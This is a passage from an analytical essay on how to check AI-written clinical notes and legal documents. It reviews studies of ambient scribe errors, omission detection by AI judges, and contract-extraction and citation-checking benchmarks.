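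People can check the right item and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors already existed when the nurses carried out their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses discussed the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse all made double-checking harder. They also recommend keeping the double-check requirement for higher-risk situations.

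On balance, the hospital evidence supports a few independent checks over many routine ones. For AI-written text, that means having the checker work out the dose from the source before it sees the draft. Asking a second model "Is 0.5 mg right?" shows it the answer first, like a nurse holding up a syringe for a colleague to confirm. ISMP warns that even independent checkers often make the same mistake when both are looking at its cause, such as a confusing label. Two models that read the same garbled transcript face the same risk.

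### Errors that leave no span

The most serious objection to checking spans is that an omission leaves no span to mark. If omissions are the most common kind of error, harder checks on doses and dates improve the part of the text that needed it least. They might even do harm if a reader who knows that software has checked every dose trusts the note more and looks less carefully for what is missing.

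Estimates of the omission rate vary widely. In their census, Fox and colleagues compare their figure with those from three earlier audits of AI-written notes, led by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg.

| Audit | Notes examined | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | 83% for one, 54% for the other |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five platforms, 14 simulated consultations | 76.3% |
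| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, working from transcripts | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, 142 consultations | 23.1% |

The low figure in the last row doesn't show that newer scribes leave out less. In the earlier audits, people judged the notes by their own standards. The AI panel in the census was instructed to reject any suspected error it defensibly could, and an omission is easy to dismiss as unimportant. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The share of omissions also varied with the reviewing model. On one set of suspected errors, omissions made up 22.3% of those that one model upheld and 33.9% of those that another upheld.

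The gap almost disappears when the figures use the same unit. The census found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and physicians who reviewed their own AI-drafted notes in an earlier pilot reported 18%. None of these figures measures harm, since a missing allergy counts the same as a missing remark about the weather, but even the lowest share is too large to ignore.

A program that checks whole notes might catch what span checks miss. Fox and colleagues tested this in their omission study using AI judges, which are models that read a transcript and a note and report problems. The researchers first needed notes with nothing important missing, but all 98 clinician-written notes they examined from two public collections of consultations differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. So they had models list the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match. They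 then made flawed copies, 293 with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered.

The researchers ran eight versions of a judge. The versions differed in whether they looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether they ran once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the intact note, with a tie counting as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts. The judge the researchers use in their own production system did no better, scoring 0.89 on added or altered facts and 0.52 on missing facts.

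The likely reason is that a judge can compare an added fact with the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no sentence to compare. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and having software rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable detector. Splitting the question "Is anything missing?" into a list of smaller ones did help. One system listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, graded their importance, and then checked whether the note contained each one. A single long prompt that told a model to do much the same also worked, once the model had room to reason.

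| Method | Flags among notes with an omission | Flags among intact notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring judge of the eight | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no judge | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact list, flagging any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list, also flagging less important facts | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The two rows for the fact list apply the decision rule to real measurements. Widening the check to less important facts more than doubles the omissions caught, but it makes false alarms thirteen times as common. Flagging a note if any critical fact is missing caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging the software's answers into a score and applying a cut-off, at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average, so intact notes scored 95.3% complete and notes with an omission scored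 92.9%.

These results come with some qualifications. The eight judges could not reason before answering. When one was allowed to, its score on missing facts rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added and altered facts also rose, so the gap remained. A judge from Google's Gemini family caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, but it too was much better at spotting added facts. The rates also changed on real notes from commercial scribes, where each note has more than one gap. Of the real notes in which the census had found no error, the fact list flagged 22.4% and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. After the researchers reset the prompt's threshold, it caught 32.2% of notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the others.

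People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study the researchers cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages missed most omissions and most other errors, at about the same rate.

### Turning gaps into slots

The success of the fact list suggests a partial reply to the objection. If a document must contain certain items, a template can give each one a slot, and a program can find the empty slots. A template for the invented patient's note might have slots for allergies, drug, dose, frequency and end date. If the note stopped at "twice daily", the end date slot would be empty. The drug slot would also be empty, because the invented line never names the drug.

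The objection narrows what the four premises support but doesn't refute any of them. Harder checks on spans protect against wrong content. Where a missing item could do serious harm, the text also needs to be checked against a list of required items.

A fixed list covers only what its author expected. No standard template has a field for a patient's remark that they will be travelling next week without a fridge for their medicine. A list drawn from the transcript could include that remark, but it would also include many facts that a good note leaves out. When Fox and colleagues tried a simple version of such a list, with about 62 facts per consultation, it flagged 98.7% of the intact notes.

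A missing fact is even harder to catch when it still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might omit an allergy from the section where a doctor would look for it, yet mention it in passing further down. The study included 57 notes that fully restated the removed fact elsewhere. The fact list caught none of them and the single prompt caught four. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested it.

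Slots can also lead a model to invent facts. The census describes a consultation for chest pain in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A template therefore needs to allow "not stated", and a filled slot needs the same check against the source as any other high-consequence span. The fact list can't replace that check, because a note can contain every listed fact and also an invented one. On added and altered facts, the fact list's completeness score reached only 0.66, well below all eight ordinary judges.

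When a chatbot answers from memory, someone has to list in advance what the answer must cover. A developer could require every answer about a drug to cover the maximum dose and the main contraindications, but which contraindications matter depends on the patient, who may not have mentioned being pregnant or having kidney disease.

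## Evidence from medicine

The argument for extra checking assumes that most of the possible harm in a text comes from a few of its spans. If that is true, the errors that ambient scribes make in clinical notes should follow the same pattern. The fullest list of these errors is the August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues, which covers three commercial products labelled Scribes A, B and C.

### A census of three commercial scribes

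The researchers ran 142 consultations through the products. Of these, 57 were conversations between UK doctors and actors playing patients, and 45 were simulated US clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with deliberate traps. Scribe A worked from transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, while Scribes B and C worked from recordings and wrote one each. This produced 565 notes. No product had access to patient records.

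Claude Opus 5 then compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven passes, it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a reversed denial, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to move to the next stage.

Those 5,898 candidates went to a panel of two models from different developers, GPT-5.5 and, again, Claude Opus 5. Each model read the whole note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. The panel upheld 618 candidates, about one in ten.

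Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one upheld error. The traps don't explain this figure, because the recorded UK consultations had the highest rate, at 43.4%, while the scenarios with traps had a rate of 18.3%. Rates for the three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but these figures don't rank the products fairly because the products received the consultations in different ways.

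Part of the 31.3% comes from the design of the test. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would normally know the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit, but these products lacked most of that information. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%, so most of the affected notes also contained other kinds of error. The lower figure isn't an estimate for a connected product, which might make fewer of those other errors too.

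The 618 findings include repeats, because the same mistake could turn up in several passes. The researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, though another way of matching the repeats gives 352 to 529.

### Which spans were wrong

Software grouped the findings by similarity, and the table shows ten of the 17 groups. An error is "critical" if, under a written clinical rubric, it would plausibly change what a clinician does or affect the patient's safety.

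| Group | Findings | Consultations | Graded critical | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | 96 | Half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | 79 | A man called John Smith described as "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | 52 | No mention of the gastroenteritis the doctor suspected |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 17 | 12 | "Yesterday" → 9 August 2026 |
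| Examinations that never took place | 42 | 10 | 42 | Findings from a physical examination in a telephone consultation |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 30 | A heart tracing recorded as performed before anyone had booked it |
| Distorted diabetes values | 21 | 4 | 16 | "About 7.7%" → 7.0% |
| Invented years | 21 | 2 | 2 | "Last December" → December 2025 |
| False denials of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | 13 | A patient with inflamed knees "denies" swelling |
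| Alternatives recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | 14 | A choice between two antibiotics → two prescriptions |

The smaller groups come from very few consultations. All 16 false denials came from four consultations, so the census shows that scribes make this error but gives little idea of how often.

The groups for dates, years, diabetes values and false denials contain 102 of the 618 findings, about a sixth. The allergy and medication group includes wrong doses, but also missing allergies and wrong drugs. Counting that whole group would raise the total to about a third. A checker limited to numbers, dates and negations would therefore miss most of the findings the panel upheld, including an invented examination and an error that means nobody will book a test.

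The checker's list should also include drug names. One note recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. Another changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Both wrong names belong to real drugs, so a spelling check would accept them.

### A dose cut in half

In one consultation, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day and added "that's the full dose". Scribe B's note recorded this as "500mg up to four times daily".

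| | Tablets each time | Strength | Times a day | Daily maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the doctor said | 2 | 500 mg | 4 | 4,000 mg |
| What the note says | 1 | 500 mg | 4 | 2,000 mg |

A program that looked up each number from the note in the transcript would find both "500" and "four" and pass the line, because only the word "two" is missing. To catch the error, a checker has to treat the instruction as one span and compare the daily totals.

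Recording half the correct dose of a painkiller in a patient's note would often be a mild error, but the patient heard the right instruction and may be following it. If the pain continues, a second doctor who relies on the note might think there is room to double the dose. If the patient then doubled the 4,000 mg a day they were actually taking, they would take 8,000 mg a day, a dangerous overdose.

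### Invented details in place of unknowns

In every upheld error about a patient's identity, the recording didn't establish a name or a sex, and the product supplied one instead of marking it as unknown. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The researchers didn't count how often the products did mark something as unknown, so the rate of this error can't be calculated from the census.

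Dates followed a similar pattern. When a patient said that the pain had "started yesterday", the note gave the onset as 9 August 2026. A scribe that knows the date of a visit can reasonably convert "yesterday" into a date, but these products calculated it from the day the researchers ran the test and stated the result as fact. Changing "last December" to December 2025 was harder to justify, because the consultation never mentioned a year and the patient's stated age contradicted that one.

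In notes on ten telephone consultations, Scribes B and C presented physical findings as if the clinician had observed them. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had an examination section, which described the patient's rash.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested the older GPT-4 model on emergency notes from which privacy software had removed some details. The model's most common hallucination was to invent the missing details, which it did 15 times in 100 summaries despite an instruction not to add anything. In the worst case, it replaced a missing diagnosis with vertigo that was probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

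A checker can look for these errors in places where a note is more precise than its source. One patient remembered a result of about 7.7% on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months, and the note recorded 7.0%. Many doctors treat 7% as the target, so a doctor who read the wrong figure could decide to leave the patient's treatment unchanged. Omitting "about" also makes the patient's recollection look like a laboratory result.

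### How the instructions change the count

The figure of one note in three depends on how strict the reviewers were. To measure how much, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors. They kept the evidence and settings the same but gave it a more lenient instruction, which was to keep any error, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

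| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review kept every error that the panel had upheld and added 889 more. The share of the same notes reported to contain errors could therefore be "one in four" or "nearly all", and neither is the true rate. The model also matters, since GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 hardly changed the total.

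The instruction affected the results far more for some kinds of error than for others. The panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Wrong doses and values ranked near the top under both instructions, as one would expect if disputes about numbers are easy to settle.

Published error rates are hard to compare because studies use different standards for what counts as an error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, found reported hallucination rates between 1.47% and 61.6%. The studies also used different models and documents, but the standards alone could account for much of the gap. In one vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as errors. NHS England tells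 hospitals and surgeries to obtain an error rate from the supplier of their AI scribe. Unless a hospital also sees the instructions the reviewers followed, it can't tell whether a low rate reflects a better product or more lenient reviewing.

### Severity grades and clinicians' checks

Severity ratings were also unstable. In the panel's rating, Claude Opus 5 put only 2 of the 44 invented dates in the highest category of importance, but under the clinical rubric it graded 12 as critical. Because the model was the same, the difference comes from the question it was answering.

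Date errors are probably the hardest type to grade for severity without knowing the patient. The day a rash appeared seldom matters, but doctors treating a stroke need to know when the symptoms began to decide whether clot-dissolving drugs are safe.

Across all groups, 476 of 617 findings (about three-quarters) were graded critical under the rubric. The importance filter and the panel had already removed most of the minor findings, so this proportion does not apply to scribe errors as a whole.

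Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician on the research team read 21 findings that the panel had upheld and nine that it had rejected, and judged 20 of the 21 and all nine of the others to be genuine errors. A clinician from outside the team read 12 other upheld findings and four other rejected ones, and judged all 16 to be genuine errors.

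This is encouraging, but the samples are small. The clinicians checked 33 of the 618 upheld findings, and the results are compatible with a true accuracy of about 76% or 77%. The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and none of the items was a deliberate fake. The checks therefore can't show whether the panel was very accurate or the clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags. The rejected items suggest that the panel was too strict, at least about errors it had rated important.

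The clinicians also graded severity. The physician on the team rated four of 20 errors higher than their rubric grades, and the outside clinician rated three of 12 lower. No grade differed by more than one step, but the scale has only three steps. A checker needs to distinguish errors that could change a patient's treatment from those that only make the record worse, and these are one step apart.

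The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its products in the census and published their prompts and findings, so others can repeat the method on a different scribe.

### Errors per sentence

The largest sentence-by-sentence study also came from a company, TORTUS, which makes an AI scribe. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, about 190 in all, and classed 44% of those as major. TORTUS reports that 43% of the hallucinations were complete fabrications and 30% were errors of negation, which implies a negation error in roughly one sentence in 230.

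A rate of 1.47% sounds much better than one note in three, but it counts sentences. Suppose that a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, whatever happens in the others. The chance that the note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. Errors in real notes tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, and the two studies used different standards, so the close match with the census's 31.3% is partly luck. The calculation does show that a low error rate per sentence can still leave a doctor with a faulty note several times a day.

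The two studies differ on negation. Of the 298 additions and wrong statements that the panel upheld from the census's targeted passes, 24 (8%) came from the pass that looked for reversed statements, far below the sentence study's 30%. The sentence study tested GPT-4, an older model, in 18 set-ups, and its doctors may have defined the category differently. Neither figure is reliable enough to predict how often a current scribe will drop a negation.

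### Errors that begin with mishearing

Some errors are already in the transcript. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, had Google's NotebookLM transcribe 12 conversations between medical students and actors playing patients. The software replaced or dropped 3.3% of the words. Transcripts contained an average of 19 errors that changed the meaning, eight of them in medical terms. The terms it got wrong included the drug names atorvastatin and lisinopril.

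The software made mistakes in 7.2% of the patients' words and only 1.9% of the students'. The higher rate for patients is a concern because they are usually the ones who report allergies and current drugs. Clearer recordings reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, and prompting the model to expect medical terms made no difference.

Many transcription errors never reach the note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes, four commercial and one free, on recordings of 14 simulated visits. The four scribes that produced transcripts made an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, and about a fifth of those did. The researchers suggest that the language model compensates for some speech recognition errors. Finding the errors that remain requires checking the note against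 the recording.

### How concentrated the harm is

Anderson and colleagues also compared each note with a list of the facts it should have contained. The scribes left out or misreported 26.3% of them, an average of 16.4 errors per note. Two clinicians then rated each error for the harm it could cause. About three errors per note, fewer than a fifth, could have caused moderate or severe harm. Only 13 errors in all 70 notes, roughly 1%, could have caused severe harm or death.

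GPT-4's emergency summaries had a similar distribution. A senior emergency physician scored the potential harm of every error from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Of more than 90 errors, only three scored 4 or higher, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

Both studies support the premise that a few errors account for most of the harm, but they give less support for finding those errors by looking for digits. Of the 13 severe errors that Anderson and colleagues describe, nine involved omissions and five involved medication, with some overlap. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin, and another replaced a drug for Parkinson's disease with one for epilepsy. The three worst errors in the emergency summaries were the invented stroke, the omission of an eye pressure measurement, and the failure to mention that staff had called an emergency stroke team.

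The only error that the clinicians thought could kill involved several kinds of mistake. The simulated patient had pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor planned to admit the patient at once and start 4.5 g of the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam. According to the free scribe's note, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. The note omitted the drug and dose, so a check on numbers would have had nothing to examine, but a check on conditions such as "if" and "only" might have caught the delay.

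The type of span most prone to error also varies with the kind of document. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of operations to remove blood clots from stroke patients' brains. The wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and the wrong blood vessel for another 31%. In the census, the pass that checked for left-right confusion produced only 4 of the 618 upheld findings. A hospital would be better served by a separate list of spans for each kind of document than by one list for everything.

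All of these harm scores are judgements about what an error could do. None of the studies tracked what happened to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review that found only one of 30 studies of medical summaries had analysed risks to patients.

### What signing clinicians catch

A clinician is supposed to read each note and correct it before signing. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and the regulator's reasoning depends on that review. Fox and colleagues measured errors in the notes the products wrote, but not how many of them a signing clinician would have caught.

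Some indirect evidence comes from a scribe vendor's study, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes and clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the errors, or the software may have flagged things that didn't matter. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research on dictated notes in which between 4.8% and 71% of the signed versions still contained errors, a range too wide to support any estimate. The best direct evidence is still the simulation in which primary care physicians sent at least a third of the faulty draft replies without editing them, though it tested messages to patients rather than notes.

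*Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed UK family doctors in August 2025, including 141 who were using an AI scribe. About a third of those users (45) said they saw errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant to critical implications. More than half still rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. Surveys like this can only count the errors that doctors noticed, so they leave out the unnoticed errors, which matter most here.

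Patients sometimes find errors that clinicians missed. Healthwatch, the official patient watchdog for England, includes several such cases in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, who worked in healthcare, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary, and staff told them it was a typo. In a poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if clinicians clearly committed to checking the output.

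*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more cases reported to the watchdog Healthwatch. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, and the patient was wrongly told they had the damage. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed the drug nor discussed it. Healthwatch received only 44 stories, from people who chose to respond, so they show the kinds of error that can get past a clinician but not how often this happens.

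Fortune (2025) reports that an AI summary gave an NHS patient a false diagnosis of diabetes. The rules for that kind of tool required a clinician to review its output before it went into the patient's record, but the practice appears to have let the errors through.

Official approval doesn't guarantee that an AI scribe's notes are accurate. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) describes an audit in which most of the scribes Ontario had approved for doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes. The evidence is limited, because the tests used only two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

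It is also unclear whether scribes make more errors than the people they replace. The census included no clinicians' notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 30 raters scored the notes of eleven scribes below those of 18 human note-takers on every measure of quality. They also cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Given the 20% rate for physicians, the vendor's study may have counted as hallucinations some statements that doctors would defend, but it applied the same standard to both sets of notes. One patient told Healthwatch that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

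For clinicians who have to sign notes now, Fox and colleagues recommend reading five places closely:

- the allergies, drugs and doses
- any physical examination, especially after a telephone call
- the patient's name and sex, if the record didn't supply them
- the diagnosis that the clinician gave aloud
- tests and prescriptions that the note presents as already done

The list is based on where errors appeared in the census, and it seems sensible. But the researchers haven't tested whether clinicians who follow it catch more errors, or whether they read the rest of the note less carefully. They propose a study in which clinicians review the same notes at a realistic speed.

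## Evidence from contracts, court filings and financial documents

AI-written extracts from contracts are easier to check than clinical notes in one respect, because the source is a fixed, signed text rather than a recording that can be misheard. Anyone can compare the extract with the contract line by line. Lawyers use models to extract particular clauses, such as the cap on a supplier's liability, and a client may rely on the result for months or years.

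### Error rates by type of clause

In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) audited this kind of extraction on 510 commercial contracts from CUAD, a public collection in which experts have marked the passages for 41 types of clause. Four models received each contract in full and had to return the relevant passages for every clause type or report that there were none. Three runs per model produced about 249,000 answers. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the extracts with the experts' passages, with instructions to count an extract as wrong if any number, date, modal verb, negation or exception differed.

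The table gives the share of extracts with wrong content, among clauses that the model had correctly found to be present.

| Type of clause | Examples | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Liability caps, minimum orders | 67.5% | 70.3% | 66.8% | 74.3% |
| Obligation or entitlement | Non-compete clauses, audit rights | 67.3% | 64.8% | 69.1% | 73.6% |
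| Factual | Parties, governing law | 36.0% | 44.3% | 39.3% | 46.9% |
| Temporal | Expiry dates, notice periods | 29.5% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 35.1% |
| All types | | 50.9% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 56.5% |

Within each model, the best and worst types are about 40 percentage points apart. A buyer who saw only the bottom row would miss this, because the models' overall error rates are all about 50%.

For every model, the judge attributed between 62% and 71% of the errors to "scope", so the top row doesn't mean that models get two-thirds of contract figures wrong. The judge's instructions don't define "scope", but it seems to cover extracts that take in the wrong part of a clause or the wrong range of cases. For GPT-5.2, dropped and added conditions account for roughly another 26% of errors, which leaves at most about 12% for wrong numbers, wrong dates, changed modal verbs and everything else. The true share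 could be somewhat higher, because an extract with both a wrong figure and the wrong scope got only one label.

Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that models do badly on numeric clauses because they replace the real amount with a typical one, such as a $5 million cap. Their evidence is that the errors persisted despite detailed notes on these clauses in the prompt. But those notes explain which clauses count as a liability cap, not how to copy the amount, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

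Dates had the lowest error rate, probably because most temporal items are a single value that a model can copy word for word. An obligation has more parts that a model can lose, including its modal verb, its triggering conditions and its exceptions (which work much like negations). Error rates varied widely among the 27 types of obligation. Averaged over the four models, they were 42.7% for the right to end a contract without giving a reason and 88.6% for duties that continue after the contract ends. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than the temporal group's.

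These rates cover only clauses that the model found. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate of the four at deciding whether a clause was present, and it invented the fewest clauses, but it missed 52.8% of numeric clauses and found and correctly reproduced only 12.1% of those in the contracts. A cautious model can therefore score well overall and still leave out most of the liability caps.

### Errors that add and errors that drop

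Two models with the same error rate can mislead a client in opposite ways. Yadav and Gurugubelli measure this with an index:

direction = (% of errors that add a condition − % of errors that drop one) / 100

GPT-5.2 scored +0.16, so it mostly added conditions that the contract didn't contain. Qwen3-32B (−0.20) and Llama 3.3 70B (−0.19) mostly omitted conditions from the contract, while Gemini 3 Flash (−0.02) did both nearly equally. For example, omitting "within 50 miles" from a clause that stops a former employee from working for a competitor makes the ban appear to apply everywhere.

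The researchers consider added conditions the safer error where a missed obligation would be costly, since a reviewer can see an addition and reject it. But the reviewer can do this only by checking the contract. In the researchers' own opening example, an invented liability cap gets through review because it looks like any other cap, and it gives the client a false sense of security for months.

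All of these results depend on a single AI judge's labels, which no lawyer checked. The judge was also strict, and the census of medical notes showed how much strictness can change an error rate. The gap between types is more informative than the rates themselves, but it may partly reflect length, because a strict judge has more places to find a difference in a long clause.

### Questions for each type of clause

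Yadav and Gurugubelli also wrote a set of challenge questions for each type.

| Type | Questions |
|---|---|
| Numeric | Does the contract state this exact value, or is it just a common one? Is the unit right (per month or per year, dollars or a percentage)? Has an "up to" or "at least" dropped out? |
| Obligation or entitlement | Has "may" become "shall"? Are all the triggering conditions there? Has an "unless" or "except" gone missing? Has a limit on place, time or subject disappeared? |
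| Temporal | Does the contract state the date or period, or did the model infer it? Is the unit exact? |
| Factual | Does the fact come from the contract or from outside knowledge? Is this the company's exact legal name? |

Units of time matter because 30 days is not the same as one month. A 30-day period that starts on 1 July ends on 31 July, but a one-month period that starts the same day ends on 1 August.

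To test the questions, the researchers had a small open model, Gemma 4, extract clauses from 120 of the contracts. One copy of the model then challenged each extract using the questions for its type, and another defended it with quotations from the contract. A third copy searched the contract independently, and a fourth made the final decision. The system could add a clause only if both the search and the debate supported it.

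The number of invented clauses fell 45%, from 524 to 287, but the number of extracts with wrong content only fell from 642 to 641. The questions about lost exceptions and altered modal verbs, which were aimed at these content errors, corrected almost none of them.

The researchers' explanation is that the challenger shared the assumptions of the model that wrote the extract. The challenger and the defender ended up agreeing in 99.94% of cases, so there was little debate. The challenger also saw the extract before checking it, so its check wasn't independent. The fall in invented clauses can't be attributed to the questions, because the study didn't compare them with general ones, and the independent search may have caused most of the fall. A better test would have a different model extract the clauses on its own.

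### Flaws planted in contracts

Reviewers sometimes have to catch errors in the contract itself. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a model to plant flaws in real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. Some flaws conflict with another passage, as when one section allows 45 days to pay an invoice and another charges a late fee after 30. Others conflict with US law, for instance by setting a deadline shorter than a statute allows.

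The researchers asked four models to find the flaws and explain them. The table shows the results for commercial contracts, averaged over ten kinds of flaw. GPT-4o scored the explanations on a scale of 0 to 5.

| Model | Planted flaws found | Flags that matched no planted flaw | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 80% | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 82% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
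| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 61% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 80% | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Some of the unmatched flags may point to real defects in the original contracts, but a simpler test suggests that many were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked only whether a contract contained any discrepancy, and it answered "yes" for about nine in ten of the flawed commercial contracts. It also answered "yes" for so many sound ones that its overall accuracy was about 48%, slightly worse than chance.

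An automated filter kept only flaws that a reasonable reader would recognise at once, and rejected any that were subtle or open to interpretation. Conflicting deadlines, obligations and penalties were no easier to spot than the other flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 55% of these conflicts when they were within a commercial contract and 69% when they were between the contract and the law.

The explanations were clear but left out much of what made a flaw matter. This is a problem for readers who aren't lawyers, because clear explanations are easy to believe. When a flaw broke a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time.

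All four models are now old, and current ones would probably find more flaws. The benchmark is also open to doubt because language-technology researchers validated the flaws, and a legal expert was consulted only on the categories. The paper's text says that a worked example helped the models find more flaws, but its detailed results show that GPT-4o mini missed more in every category when given one.

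### Numbers in words and figures

Contract drafters often write a number twice, as in "thirty (30) days". Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a dispute, *Fetch Interactive Television v. Touchstream Technologies*, over a contract that gave one party "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach. Writing the number twice made the error visible but didn't show which number the parties had meant.

The habit protects against some errors and not others. Suppose the parties agreed on thirty days.

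| What the contract reads | Does the double form reveal the error? |
|---|---|
| "thirty (80) days" | Yes |
| "fifteen (30) days" | Yes |
| "fifteen (15) days" | No, because both forms are wrong |
| "thirty (30) months" | No, because the unit appears only once |

When a number is written in both words and figures, a program can compare the two without a source document, much as it can verify a check digit. This probably catches human typing slips better than a language model's errors. A person who hits the wrong key changes the figure but not the word, while a model that has already written "fifteen" will most likely continue with "(15)" even if the number is wrong. If a summary keeps only the figure, the comparison is no longer possible.

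### Three checks on a cited case

Checking a court filing usually means comparing it with text outside the document. When a lawyer cites a case, someone has to check that the case exists, that any quotation from it is exact, and that the case supports the lawyer's point.

A search in a legal database shows whether a cited case exists. In the best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed cases and quotations that ChatGPT had made up, and the court sanctioned the lawyers. Finding a case doesn't verify the quotations from it, and in one 2025 filing the lawyers had confirmed the cases but not the quotations. Checking a quotation means comparing it word by word with the published opinion, because a missing "not" or "unless" can reverse what the judge wrote.

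The hardest thing to check is whether the source supports the point. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A "yes" could cite a real rule of appellate procedure that sets a 30-day limit, but the next part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would pass both the case-exists check and the quotation check, because the rule is real and the number matches it.

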